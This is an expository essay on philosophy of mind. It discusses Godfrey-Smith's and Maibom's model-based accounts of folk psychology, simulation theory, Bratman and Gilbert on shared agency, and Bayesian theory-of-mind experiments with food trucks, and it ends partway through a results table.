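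Philosophers argued for decades over what folk psychology implies about the machinery inside our heads. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1978 that it implies nothing about the causal processes there. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit thought its claims were fairly weak, Jerry Fodor thought they were stronger, and Stich, both alone and with Ramsey and Garon, thought they were very strong. Egan defends a "minimalist" construal. Godfrey-Smith thinks that, roughly speaking, none of them is right. Each position corresponds to one way of using the model, which its defenders mistake for something the model itself requires. He says that folk psychology itself is committed to "nothing", and that "all these construals are available but none is mandatory."

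That answer follows almost directly from his definition of a model, so it is only as strong as the case that folk psychology is a model in this sense. His main evidence is how differently people use folk psychology on the road, in court and with dogs. This evidence fits his view well, but someone who agrees with Egan could say that folk psychology makes the same modest claim everywhere and that courts add further claims.

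His suggestion that people can use the model with no construal also needs some care. The driver who brakes expects the car to go left. Anyone who relies on a prediction is already assuming that the model's output matches the target's behaviour, which is a thin construal. Godfrey-Smith sometimes speaks more carefully of not having *much* of a construal. This weaker claim, that people often have no view about how the model matches what goes on inside a person, is easier to believe and seems to be all he needs.

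### Ascriptions without definite truth conditions

Godfrey-Smith holds that many everyday ascriptions of mental states do not have definite truth conditions, where a sentence's truth condition is what the world has to be like for it to be true. In his view, "She thinks it's going to rain" often lacks the fairly clear truth condition of "The umbrella is in the hall," because the speaker has settled on neither a version of the model nor a construal.

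To reach this conclusion, Godfrey-Smith needs both the fact that models make no claims and the premise that people often apply the model to somebody without forming any definite hypothesis about how it matches that person. A physicist's hypothesis about a real spring is definitely true or false even though her model makes no claims, and the neighbour's remark would be too if it were like her hypothesis.

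He supports this with the case of a US marine who applied for conscientious objector status in early April 2003, saying he did not want to kill people. As Godfrey-Smith understood it, the man had joined in the autumn of 2002, when the Iraq war was already brewing. The question "What was he thinking when he joined?" could be about whether he believed he would have to fight, or about how likely he thought it was. Someone asking it may want a set of beliefs and hopes that makes sense of both decisions, or may want to know what went through his mind as he signed. People can make progress on the question before choosing among these interpretations, for instance by suggesting that he wanted money for college and expected a desk job.

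The discussion may become sharper as it goes on, and Godfrey-Smith stresses that this can involve more than adding detail. Finding out which college the marine had in mind adds detail to his profile, but asking whether the thought of killing ever crossed his mind at the recruiting office is a different kind of question, and perhaps one that nobody was asking at the start.

Godfrey-Smith's other example comes from a conference for Pettit at the Australian National University in July 2003. After a paper by Tim Scanlon, the audience had been discussing in depth what rationality requires of anyone who has beliefs, including a responsibility to recognize reasons. Jackson then began a question by saying that he belonged to the faction that finds it obvious that some animals have beliefs. A few listeners may have placed themselves in the opposing faction, but Godfrey-Smith thinks most of them changed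 how they were thinking about belief. It seemed reasonable to them to say that dogs and cats believe things, and they had been thinking about a different kind of interpretation during the earlier discussion.

If the audience used one model and changed how they construed it, there is no need to list separate senses of "belief". The alternative is to say that the word has two senses and that the audience switched from one to the other. Godfrey-Smith asks whether people would then be using yet another sense with a three-year-old child, and how long the list of senses would be.

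### Stoljar's alternative

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar told Godfrey-Smith that varied use does not show that meaning is indefinite. People say "it's three o'clock" at two minutes past three. This is strictly false, but nobody minds, because two minutes rarely matter. Sentences about beliefs might also have a fixed meaning that speakers apply more or less strictly.

Somebody who takes this line can set the fixed standard high or low. If only creatures that recognize reasons have beliefs, "the dog thinks the postman is coming" is false, and we must explain why people find it so useful and why nobody objects to it. A standard low enough for dogs makes the sentence true, but then we must explain why courts and philosophers sometimes ask for so much more. One of the tools philosophers have for such explanations comes from Grice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes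 how he separated what a speaker means from what she only implies, and proposed principles of rational conversation that take a listener from one to the other. With a low standard, a witness who testifies that the defendant thought the gun was loaded might mean something modest and only imply that this thought explains what he did next.

Godfrey-Smith agrees with Stoljar that people can tell such stories, and he rejects any argument that puts the burden of proof on one side. He says his own option is an unconventional view of meaning but has the advantage of taking the variety of uses at face value, whereas a defender of fixed meaning has to match that meaning to one kind of use and give the others special treatment.

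This keeps his view viable but does not show that it is true. The two views should predict different responses when somebody challenges a speaker. A person told that it is really 3:02 will usually admit that she was speaking loosely. Most of Jackson's listeners, as Godfrey-Smith describes them, neither dismissed talk of a dog's beliefs as loose nor gave up what they had been saying about reasons. That is some evidence, but it rests on one participant's impression of an audience of philosophers.

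"Believes" could also work like "tall". Someone who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player, but "tall" doesn't have a separate sense for each group, and "he's tall" has a reasonably definite truth condition once it is clear whom the speaker is comparing him with. Perhaps a courtroom sets the standard for "believes" in a similar way. Godfrey-Smith would have to reply that in many conversations nothing has set the standard yet, which seems right for the first few minutes of a conversation about the marine.

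The choice of construal matters less in simpler cases. If the woman wants to stay dry, has an umbrella within reach and goes out without it, "she's certain it's going to pour" is wrong on both weak and strong construals, unless she is being absent-minded. An ascription can rule out a good deal even if it lacks a definite truth condition, so the neighbour can be mistaken about her without having settled on a construal.

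### Where simulation comes in

Simulation theory also involves models, since it is natural to describe the neighbour as using his own mind as a model of the woman's. (Robert Gordon, one of the original simulation theorists, rejects this description.) Godfrey-Smith replies that this is a different kind of model. An engineer who tests a small wing in a wind tunnel is using a physical model, a real object that represents another real object. So is a biologist who keeps bacteria in a dish to study natural selection. A population of bacteria that exists only in the biologist's equations is a theoretical model. According to simulation theory, the neighbour's own reasoning serves as a physical model, whereas in Godfrey-Smith's basic proposal the neighbour uses a theoretical model that is distinct from his own reasoning.

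Simulation is attractive because it is economical. The neighbour already has a mind, so he might not need a general understanding of minds as well. Godfrey-Smith admits that his basic proposal lacks this economy, but he sees a way to include simulation.

Some scientists build models from the top down, starting with a general principle such as F = −kx and filling in the values. Others have no equation for the whole system, so they start with a set of ingredients and work out what happens when these interact, often by running a computer simulation. Someone interpreting another person may have to work in the second way. The neighbour can see that the woman is late for an interview, that she has just had her hair done, and that her umbrella is at the far end of the garden. He can list what she believes and wants, but he knows no general principle for predicting what someone with those beliefs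 and desires will do. So he imagines being late with freshly done hair, finds that he would run back for the umbrella, and adds that decision to her profile. Other parts of the profile can come from general knowledge. For example, he knows that her bus is not coming, but he doesn't include this among her beliefs because she has not seen the notice.

Godfrey-Smith calls this an extreme case of working from the bottom up. Scientists who build models this way usually know how neighbouring ingredients affect each other, but an interpreter who runs those ingredients through his own mind needs hardly any of that knowledge.

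The mixed view also helps with an old complaint that theory-based accounts make anger and fear sound like things people postulated to explain behaviour. Surely people know anger more intimately than that, and Godfrey-Smith can agree. Perhaps people feel fear, name it and then include it in the model they use to interpret others. They then connect it with beliefs about danger, plans for escape and much else that has little to do with how fear feels.

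This view allows almost any division of labour between simulation and general knowledge. Godfrey-Smith does not say which parts of a profile people usually simulate, but he cites the psychologist Rebecca Saxe's argument that the data strongly support a substantial theoretical component. People's mistakes are one possible source of evidence. Where the neighbour simulates, his own tastes should affect the result, so if he does not mind getting wet, he may wrongly expect the woman to go without her umbrella.

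### Imagined agents in the philosophy of action

Godfrey-Smith thinks that philosophers who study action are building new versions of the folk-psychological model by tidying it, trimming it and adding to it. They often describe their work as investigating the structure of our concept of intention or deliberation, as though everybody already grasped that structure and only needed help making it explicit. He suspects that they are reluctant to acknowledge the additions because it would then be unclear what could make an addition right or wrong.

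Many smokers wish they did not want cigarettes. Some theories of action go further and stack desires about desires several levels high. Few smokers have ever wanted to want not to want a cigarette, and a philosopher who adds that level would find it hard to show that it was already in the everyday concept. If philosophers said openly that such structures belong to a model, they could ask separately what in real people resembles them. Godfrey-Smith suggests that philosophers add to the everyday concept, but he does not go through any particular analysis to show that its author did so.

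Grice openly described his approach as a kind of construction. In a lecture published in 1974–75, he proposed imagining a sequence of creatures, which he called pirots. The simplest could absorb energy without moving. Later ones had to change posture or look for food, and each got the capacities that its way of life required. The philosopher compares the results with real creatures and redesigns the pirots when they fall short. Godfrey-Smith sees an affinity with his own view because Grice also held that we can only, or can best, understand a concept like belief through such imagined agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grice thought that creatures would have an interest in ascribing mental states to one another out of mutual concern, as well as for prediction and explanation.

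The philosopher Michael Bratman took up Grice's method, and his main addition to belief and desire is the plan. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) describes how a partial plan settles a question about the future, raises the problem of how to carry it out, and filters the possible solutions. If the woman decides on Monday to walk to work on Friday, she stops considering the bus, starts looking for her waterproof shoes and turns down the offer of a lift. The belief-desire-intention architecture, which computer scientists have for artificial agents, draws on this work. Fabrizio Cariani studies the part of it that governs when an agent should reopen a decision.

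Bratman also uses his imagined planners to explain what it is to act together. Two friends taking a walk down Fifth Avenue may move exactly like two strangers walking side by side. Asarnow's *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* describes what more Bratman thinks the friends need. Each intends that they both walk, that they do so by way of both their intentions, and that their detailed plans fit together. Each keeps the intention only as long as the other does, they adjust to one another as they walk, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient for acting together.

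Margaret Gilbert, in *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, replies with a story about a buyer called Dee, who wants human-like creatures that can carry a heavy table up her steps and play string quartets. One bidder, the Bratman firm, builds its creatures from individual intentions, and Dee worries that one might change its mind and walk off. The other, the Gilbert firm, adds joint commitments, which no creature can cancel alone and which entitle the others to rebuke any that fails to do its part. Dee buys from the Gilbert firm. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, denies that acting together requires any such irreducible ingredient, and holds that the elements of individual planning are enough to construct it.

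Dee chooses the more reliable design. Gilbert also believes that real people who go for a walk together have obligations of this kind to each other. Dee's choice cannot support that belief, because a manufacturer might make creatures that are more reliable than people. Testing it would require studying people, for instance by asking whether a walker feels entitled to complain when her companion wanders off without a word. Godfrey-Smith's distinction between a model and the claims people make with it is useful here, because it is easy to confuse which design is more reliable with whether people fit that design.

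Asarnow imagines four agents that have beliefs and desires but none of Bratman's plans, as is plausibly true of small children and some animals, and cites Godfrey-Smith's paper for the idea that this kind of work is modelling. Asarnow adds other capacities step by step, including an understanding of other minds and what Asarnow calls a taste for sociality, and concludes that some of these agents could act together just as fully as Bratman's planners, though not over long stretches of time. Asarnow also doubts that any single phenomenon deserves the name "shared agency". If none does, an account of toddlers without plans and an account of string quartets with them need not be rival analyses of one concept.

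## Maibom's account: knowing models instead of laws

The neighbour who predicts that the woman will open her umbrella would have trouble stating a law that covers her. He might suggest that people who expect rain take an umbrella, but some take a raincoat, some drive, and some have lost their umbrella. If he added "unless something stops them", almost nothing would count against his law, and it would hardly help him predict what anyone will do. Most people can produce only a handful of generalisations like this. This is awkward for the theory-theory, because we would expect somebody who uses a theory every day to be able to state it.

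The philosopher Heidi Maibom takes up this puzzle in *The Mindreader and the Scientist* (2003). Theory-theorists usually answer that people know the theory only tacitly, as they know the grammar of their language. Maibom thinks people know about minds in the ordinary way, but have few laws to offer because they know a stock of models and how to apply them.

### The comparison with grammar

According to Robins in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, most theory-theorists rely on this comparison but say little about what tacit knowledge of psychology would involve.

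Maibom had already examined the comparison in her doctoral thesis (Maibom 2000). She set out to show that the theory-theory was true and that people's theory of mind was both tacit and innate, but she reports in the preface that she ended up doing none of this. She takes knowledge of wh-traces, the silent positions that linguists posit in questions, as a clear case of tacit knowledge. Many English speakers, hardly any of whom have heard of traces, will shorten "Who do you want to invite?" to "Who do you wanna invite?" but balk at "Who do you wanna win?" On one standard explanation, the "who" in the second question has left a trace between "want" and "to", which blocks the contraction.

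She then asks whether folk psychology fits any of three accounts of tacit knowledge. Noam Chomsky holds that tacit knowledge is unconscious but has a content, and that it affects thought and behaviour because of that content. Stich adds that people cannot bring it to mind and that it hardly interacts with their beliefs. Martin Davies distinguishes it from ordinary belief by the Generality Constraint, which requires that a person be able to recombine the concepts in her beliefs. If she can think that the cat is hungry and that the postman is late, she can also think that the postman is hungry. A speaker's knowledge of traces does not have to meet this constraint, since she can have it without the concept of a trace.

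Folk psychology doesn't look tacit on any of these accounts. If somebody asks the neighbour whether frightened people tend to avoid what frightens them, he consciously agrees, and he may volunteer that tired people lose their tempers. What he knows about minds also interacts freely with his other beliefs. When he learns that a new medicine makes patients suspicious, he expects a friend who takes it to misread a kind remark. A student who learns about traces, by contrast, still hears the same questions as wrong. The neighbour can also combine the concept of belief with any person and any content he can think about.

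The neighbour's assent is the weak point, because he may agree that frightened people avoid things only because he has just imagined being frightened, as a simulation theorist would expect. According to Robins, we can credit people with tacit knowledge that explains what they do only if they really possess it, rather than merely behave as if they did, and use it in the particular form the theorist describes. It seems reasonable to ask the same of ordinary knowledge. Maibom's tests are good evidence that people's knowledge of minds isn't hidden from them as grammar is, but the neighbour could pass all of them and still use something other than that knowledge when he interprets the woman at the gate.

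Some theory-theorists already held a milder view. Botterill calls folk psychology only "weakly tacit", meaning that people have not stated it but could recover it. This is close to Maibom's position on access. Godfrey-Smith accepts her criticism too, but he thinks it removes only one argument for tacit knowledge, and that there may be others.

### What people can say if they do not know laws

If people's knowledge of minds is ordinary, it is harder to explain why they can state so little of it. In 2000 Maibom still took a theory to be a set of lawlike generalisations, and she left two difficulties for later: the "other things being equal" clauses that such generalisations need, and how to compile a folk theory that explains anything. By 2003 she had adopted Giere's account of theories. She proposed that people know theoretical models, together with hypotheses about how the models match real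 people, and that they can state this knowledge given time and reflection.

Suppose somebody asks the neighbour to describe a person who expects rain, hates getting wet and keeps an umbrella by the door. He can say a lot about her. She will take the umbrella, though she might leave it if she were running for a bus. She would be annoyed to find that her son had borrowed it, and if a friend told her the forecast had changed, she would probably put it back. None of this is a law about everybody. A physicist who knows the pendulum model well would be in much the same position, able to describe the model in detail but not to state exceptionless truths about everything that swings.

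Giere himself had complained that psychologists were working with the wrong picture of science. Andrews, Spaulding and Westra (2020), in *Introduction to Folk Psychology*, describe his criticism of the view, defended by Alison Gopnik and others, that young children build and revise a theory of mind by the methods scientists use. He did not object to the theory-theory itself, but he thought Gopnik had misunderstood scientific theories, which he took to be models rather than sets of propositions. Children could start building models early through analogy and association. A model can also contain more kinds of element than a list of sentences can, and people want more from a model than accuracy.

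*Baby in the Labcoat* reports that Giere also raised a different problem, which he called "the 1492 problem". Organised science is only about 500 years old, so Gopnik and her colleague Andrew Meltzoff asked why humans have the mental equipment for it at all. They suggested that the equipment evolved because it helps infants and young children to learn. But children were learning long before 1492, when science as we know it did not yet exist, so presumably science needed something besides the equipment of childhood. Giere's *The Scientist as Adult* (1996) nevertheless accepts much of what Gopnik says about scientists as thinkers.

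Maibom does not need to solve Gopnik's 1492 problem, because she compares what adults know about minds with the contents of a scientific theory. This comparison does not require children to learn as scientists do.

### Exceptions and idealization

Maibom also uses Giere's account to explain the role of idealization in folk psychology. Churchland's law about belief holds "barring confusion, distraction and so on", and it is hard to see how anyone could finish the list. On a Giere-style account, the law needs no such clause because it describes an imagined agent who never gets confused or distracted. The neighbour makes a separate claim when he supposes that the woman at the gate is enough like this agent in how she decides about umbrellas this morning. If her phone rings and she walks off without the umbrella, that claim was wrong, but he doesn't have to change his mind about what an undistracted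 person would have done.

A sceptic can reply that this only moves the exceptions from the law into the phrase "closely enough". If that phrase just means "so that my prediction comes true", the neighbour's claim is as empty as a law that ends "unless something stops them". He has to be able to tell, at least some of the time, whether the model will fit before he sees what the woman does. He often can. He would not rely on it if she were sleepwalking, and would rely on it less if she had just had terrible news. But then he knows something beyond the model, and Maibom needs to say what kind of knowledge that is.

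### Fitting the model to a person

Maibom addresses this in *In Defence of (Model) Theory Theory* (2009), which appeared in a journal issue about a rival view of folk psychology. Daniel Hutto's introduction to the issue, *Folk Psychology as Narrative Practice* (2009), discusses the idea that people may need special training with stories before they can explain actions by reasons. The idea appeals partly because general principles seem to lack the detail needed to deal with actual people.

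Suppose Ruth has not answered Sam's message for four days. Sam knows that people sometimes avoid those they are angry with or ashamed to face, forget to reply, or think a message needs no reply. To choose among these explanations, he needs facts that no general theory of mind contains, such as that Ruth owes him money, that she always takes a week to reply, or that her mother is in hospital. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maibom argues that a theory made of models can explain how people adjust their general understanding to this kind of knowledge, which lies outside the theory's core. She treats the hypotheses that link a model to a real person as a form of know-how. Without this practical ability, someone could understand the imagined agents in the models and still know very little about Ruth.

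This weakens her claim that people can say what they know, because people often can't put know-how into words. Sam may be unable to explain how he could tell that Ruth's "I'm fine" meant the opposite. But his knowledge still differs from that of the speaker who has never heard of traces, because it changes with everything else he learns about Ruth, and he can improve it by asking her. A tennis player's sense of where to stand is similar, and nobody thinks it is a hidden theory like grammar.

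It is also hard to explain an ability that people can recognize but not spell out. Saying that Sam knows how to fit the model to Ruth comes close to repeating that he understands her. Maibom's account would explain more if it described how people acquire this ability, and Hutto's narratives are one plausible source. A child who has heard twenty stories about quarrels has heard the idea of anger applied to twenty different cases. If stories do teach this ability, Maibom and Hutto could both be partly right, though Hutto would no longer have an argument against every kind of theory.

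The encyclopedia lists Maibom among the defenders of the model view and describes that view as an appeal to tacit or unconscious "subpersonal" processes, which go on in a person's brain and are not things she does. This description fits badly with the 2003 argument. One can reconcile the two by separating the knowledge from the process of using it. Sam may form a picture of Ruth without noticing how, and still be able to tell a friend what the picture contains.

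### Differences from Godfrey-Smith

Maibom and Godfrey-Smith start from the same account of models, but Maibom connects it with the work of Patrick Suppes and the semantic view, on which every theory is a family of models. On her account, folk psychology is therefore still a theory, as the title of her 2009 paper indicates, and an eliminativist can still ask whether it is false. She aims to show how people can know folk psychology.

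Godfrey-Smith sees a drawback in Maibom's alliance with the semantic view, whose defenders usually require an isomorphism between model and target. Suppose the neighbour's profile of the woman contains one desire and two beliefs that jointly lead her to fetch the umbrella. A full isomorphism would require three separate states in her, related in the same way. The driver who wonders whether the man ahead wants to turn left doesn't need that kind of match. Godfrey-Smith thinks the main attraction of models is that people can use the same one under many construals, from the driver's to the law court's, and he finds no such flexibility in Maibom's treatment.

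Maibom could get some of this back. A defender of the semantic view may ask for a match with only part of the model, such as what the woman sees and does, and the practical knowledge in Maibom's 2009 paper might include knowing how much of a match to expect. Maibom and Godfrey-Smith would still disagree about whether people need a hypothesis at all. Maibom thinks people have knowledge about a real person only when they combine the model with a hypothesis, whereas Godfrey-Smith thinks they can often get by without much of a construal. Maibom's position is easier to defend when the question is what people *know*. Two colleagues who swap suggestions about Petra's motives, without any view of how these match Petra, may be doing something useful, but it would be odd to say they already know why she turned down the job.

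Maibom's view of simulation is less clear. Godfrey-Smith suspects that her account has no room for his mixed view, in which people fill in parts of a profile by running their own reasoning. But Shannon Spaulding, who has developed the model view further, describes Maibom's proposal as a hybrid version of the theory-theory. The claim that people know models doesn't seem to rule simulation out. For example, someone may know that grief belongs in a profile and still have to imagine being bereaved to work out what comes next.

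Maibom has a reason to be careful here. In her thesis, she warned that if every body of knowledge counts as a theory, the simulation theory may turn into a theory-theory, because people who simulate also draw on knowledge. Robins gives an example from Martin Davies and Tony Stone. Before Sam can learn anything about Ruth by imagining himself in her place, he has to assume that if he would feel a certain way in some situation, she would too, other things being equal. That assumption is a generalisation about minds, though a very small one. An account on which people use both models and simulation needs to say what each one does. Otherwise, the word "model" just hides the old dispute. Godfrey-Smith's mixed view begins to explain how the two divide the work.

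### Models of restaurants

*Social Systems* (2007) widens Maibom's account. As Andrews and colleagues explain, she holds that people use models of goal-directed behaviour and models of social norms and roles as well as folk-psychological models of belief and desire. In her example, a customer who orders soup expects the waiter to bring it and, later, the bill. He could wonder whether the waiter wants a large tip or believes the manager is watching, but he doesn't need to. His guesses about the waiter's mind could all be wrong and his predictions would still come true, because they rest on his knowledge of what waiters do. Maibom suggests that he needs to consider the waiter's beliefs and desires only if the waiter does something strange, such as sitting down at the table and eating the customer's food.

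She probably underestimates how often he needs them. If somebody drops a tray just as the customer says "soup", he repeats the order because he thinks the waiter may not have heard. The customer is keeping track of what the waiter knows, even though there is nothing strange about this waiter. He can use a model of a restaurant to predict that waiters bring what people order, but the model works only while the waiter has the order right. Perhaps the customer takes this for granted most of the time and thinks about the waiter's mind when he has reason to doubt it.

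Even so, the example bears on the dispute about eliminativism. Churchland began from the fact that people predict one another remarkably well, and defenders of belief often treat this success as evidence for beliefs. If customers can predict waiters from their roles alone, some of the success comes from what people know about restaurants. The case for beliefs then has to rest on predictions that people can't make from roles and routines, such as that a waiter who misheard the order will bring fish.

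### Do the models form one family?

Biologists can call many imaginary populations "the" one-locus model because they build them from the same components. Maibom's models of waiters and goal-seekers don't obviously share components with Godfrey-Smith's profiles, so "model" may be only a broad label for them all, as "document" is for a map and a recipe.

In *Model Theory*, Shannon Spaulding proposes that people start from a shared core, an idea she takes from Godfrey-Smith. She adds that some of the core's elements are innate, and argues that this explains why the basic features of folk psychology seem to be common across cultures. With experience, people elaborate the core into models of social groups and particular individuals, incorporating what they know about norms, institutions, stereotypes and a person's history. Some of these models are detailed, and others are rough sketches that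 people make up on the spot.

The post summarises an argument from Spaulding's book *How We Understand Others* (2018). She thinks other theories of how people attribute mental states focus too much on accuracy. People use a detailed model when a mistake would matter to them or when the situation is very unusual. When they want a quick answer, they use a sketch based on themselves if the other person seems to belong to their own group, and on a stereotype if not. They also use models to justify what they already thought. Spaulding concludes that mistakes are common. Evan Westra's *When is mindreading accurate?* objects that a sketch can be less precise without being less accurate, just as a forecast of rain in July can be as accurate as a forecast of rain on the morning of 3 July. A passenger who assumes that the stranger beside her wants to get home is almost certainly right, although she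 knows very little about him.

In *Understanding Others: The Person Model Theory* (2015), the philosopher Albert Newen argues that people organise what they know about people into models of individuals, including themselves, and models of types of people, such as students or managers. A person model can combine someone's face, voice, habits, feelings and opinions. Sam's model of his grandmother might contain her cough, the way she holds a teacup and her views on his haircut.

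Spaulding's and Newen's proposals seem to differ about what happens when people learn something general. Suppose Sam reads that people who have not slept tend to take neutral remarks as hostile. If all his models share a core, he can add this once and apply it to Ruth, his manager and his grandmother. If he has a separate model for each of them, he apparently has to add it three times. Newen could reply that Sam also has a model of the tired person, or of people in general. But a model of people in general that feeds into all the others looks much like Spaulding's core. They could still disagree about whether the general model comes before the models of individuals, since a child might begin with a model of her mother and only later work out what her mother has in common with other people.

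The restaurant example fits neither proposal well. Spaulding would have the customer add the waiter's role to a model that already contains beliefs and desires, but Maibom's point was that the customer can use the role without them. Jara-Ettinger and Dunham go further in Maibom's direction. Bownds (2025) reports in *The Institutional Stance* that they credit humans with two equally powerful intuitive theories, one for representing minds and one for institutions. If they are right, knowledge of waiters does not build on knowledge about beliefs, and a shared core cannot unite Maibom's three kinds of model.

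The two kinds of model do share a use. The customer can treat the same man as a waiter or as somebody with a sore foot who wants his shift to end, and can switch when one model fails. This shared use makes the models worth studying together, but it doesn't make them versions of one model. A discovery that discredited talk of beliefs might leave people's models of restaurants more or less intact.

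### Does the view exclude anything?

The model view is now so broad that a defender can apparently accommodate whatever psychologists find out about how people understand one another by saying that people have a model of it. The models may be innate or learned, explicit or implicit, detailed or sketchy. They may be about minds, roles or particular kinds of people, such as grandmothers, and people may fill them in from general knowledge or by simulation.

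Maibom raised a version of this worry in her thesis, against Stich and Shaun Nichols, who count any use of an internally represented body of information about psychology as the use of a theory. She objected that calling something a theory then tells us almost nothing about it. The same would be true of "model" if it meant any organised information about people.

In the comments under Spaulding's post, a reader named Luke suggested that a model of a group might be a set of instructions for simulating its members. If Sam's model of Italians includes a love of pasta, he pretends to love pasta and then lets his own decision-making run. Spaulding replied that her models can include some simulation, but that stereotypes about a group should play no part when people simulate, because they play no part in people's own decisions. This doesn't fully answer Luke, since in his version the stereotype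 only selects what Sam pretends, and the rest is ordinary simulation. Spaulding also said that she was not very excited about having the old debate again. She cares more about building a good general account than about showing that it is incompatible with every other one, and she counts it in her favour that the account already explains the diversity that rival theories could explain only in principle. But explaining diversity is weak support for a theory that allows for everything.

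A better reply begins by admitting that "the model view" names a research programme. Andrews and colleagues say the same of pluralism, the wider movement that studies the many ways in which people understand one another. They call it a "big tent" whose members share no particular model of social understanding. Nobody can refute a research programme, but its members make claims that could be wrong. Maibom denies that people rely on a store of universal laws, and she holds that they can say much of what they know about minds if they have time to think. She would be mistaken if people could say no more about beliefs than about traces, however patiently somebody questioned them. Her view and Godfrey-Smith's also conflict with any pure simulation theory on which people need no general understanding of minds.

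A model also has more structure than a body of information needs, because its parts depend on one another. Suppose Sam has decided that Ruth is angry about his message, then discovers he sent it to an old number. With a working model of Ruth, he can change several expectations at once. She is probably not angry, she will be puzzled if he complains, and she may well answer when he sends it again. He could not work this out from only a list of facts about her, such as "slow to reply" and "easily offended".

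If this reply is right, some of the things people use to predict one another are not models. "Librarians are shy" is just a label if people use it only to expect librarians to be quiet. It becomes part of a model when somebody uses it to work out that a librarian will dread giving a speech and may therefore be grateful for an excuse. Spaulding would have to accept that some quick judgements from stereotypes fall outside her theory, but that seems better than stretching the word "model" to cover them.

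The interpreter must also be the one who uses the structure. The philosopher Marc Slors, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, warns against what he calls the model-model fallacy, in which a theorist describes a social skill with a model that includes beliefs and desires, then assumes that people exercise the skill by using such a model. For example, two strangers who meet in a narrow corridor each step aside. A theorist can describe this by attributing to each a belief about where the other is heading, but they may just be reacting to each other's movements. A psychologist could test this by telling one stranger that the other is about to turn into a side door and seeing whether the stranger who was told still steps aside.

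## Evidence that people interpret one another with models

Suppose the corridor test comes out as expected, and a stranger who knows that the other man is about to turn off does not step aside. He wasn't just reacting to the other man's movements. But he may have applied a law about people who are turning off, imagined himself about to turn off, or worked out what an agent with that plan would do next. He would keep walking whichever method he used, so psychologists need cases in which the methods lead to different behavior.

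Pure simulation theory predicts that people's mistakes about others will reflect how their own minds work. It is much harder to tell whether people use models or laws, because somebody who knows the laws that govern an imagined agent, and can apply several of them at once, will make the same predictions as somebody who imagines the agent. Stich and Nichols, in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, use "theory-theory" so broadly that they would count the model view as a version of it. An experiment can still show whether people's knowledge of minds is connected as the parts of a model are, so that a new guess about what somebody believes changes their guesses about what she wants.

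### Working backwards from an action

Bayesian theory of mind is the most precise hypothesis of this kind. On this hypothesis, an observer assumes that people act roughly rationally, and works backwards from what they do to what they believe and want. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

*P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)*

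The last term is how likely a combination of belief and desire seemed to the observer before the person acted. The term before it is how likely someone with that belief and desire is to act as she did. The observer multiplies the two for every combination, then scales the results to add up to 1 (the sign ∝ means "is proportional to").

Suppose the neighbour sees the woman leave without her umbrella. Beforehand, he thought there was a 0.5 chance that she expected rain and a 0.8 chance that she minded getting wet, and he saw no connection between the two.

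| Expects rain | Minds getting wet | Chance beforehand | Chance of leaving the umbrella | Product | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| No | No | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

He now thinks there is only a 0.21 chance that she expects rain, and a 0.70 chance that she minds getting wet. Then his wife mentions that ten minutes ago the woman was complaining about the coming downpour. This leaves only the first two rows, and the chance that she minds getting wet falls to 0.04/0.12, or one third. Learning about her beliefs has changed his mind about her desires. If he had relied on a simple cue, such as "people without umbrellas don't mind the rain", his wife's remark would not have changed his view of whether she minds getting wet.

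The fourth column introduces the assumption of rationality, which does not require people to always choose the best option. In one common version, the chance that an agent chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better one. When the woman gave rain a 0.3 chance, taking the umbrella had an expected cost of 1 and leaving it had an expected cost of 3. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 1, she takes the umbrella 88 per cent of the time, and if β is 3, more than 99 per cent of the time.

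Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extended this to agents who move around and learn as they go. Their formula for a single action has more parts:

*P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)*

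What the agent sees depends on where she is and what is in her line of sight. She updates her earlier beliefs based on what she sees, then acts on her new beliefs and her desires. This is the graded version of the belief-desire model, which assigns a number to every step.

### The food-truck experiments

In their first experiment, participants watched animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his campus, which has only two parking spaces. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far one. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants rated how much he liked each truck and what he had expected to find behind the building. They judged that he liked the Mexican truck best and the Lebanese one least, and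 that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. The Mexican truck never appears, so participants could not have reached that answer by assuming that people want whatever they walk towards.

Baker and colleagues analysed the ratings of 16 adults from a subject pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They compared the average ratings for 73 animations with the predictions of their model and of three simpler ones. One assumed that the student always knows where the trucks are. Another assumed that walking takes him no effort. The third predicted the ratings directly from his movements, without attributing mental states to him.

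In the second experiment, 176 adults online made inferences about the world instead of the agent's mind. They saw the path of somebody looking for lunch, but not the three food carts, which were Afghani, Burmese and Colombian. They knew that he liked the Afghani cart best and the Colombian cart least, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. In one case he looked into the north hall, walked on until he could see into the west hall, then returned to the north hall. Most participants inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north hall and the Afghani cart in the west. He had passed up his second choice to look for his favourite, and had presumably found it closed.

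The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgments. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated. Baker and colleagues tested each model on scenarios they had not used to fit it, so that a model could not do well merely by having more adjustable numbers.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
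| Full Bayesian model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows where the food is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movements only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

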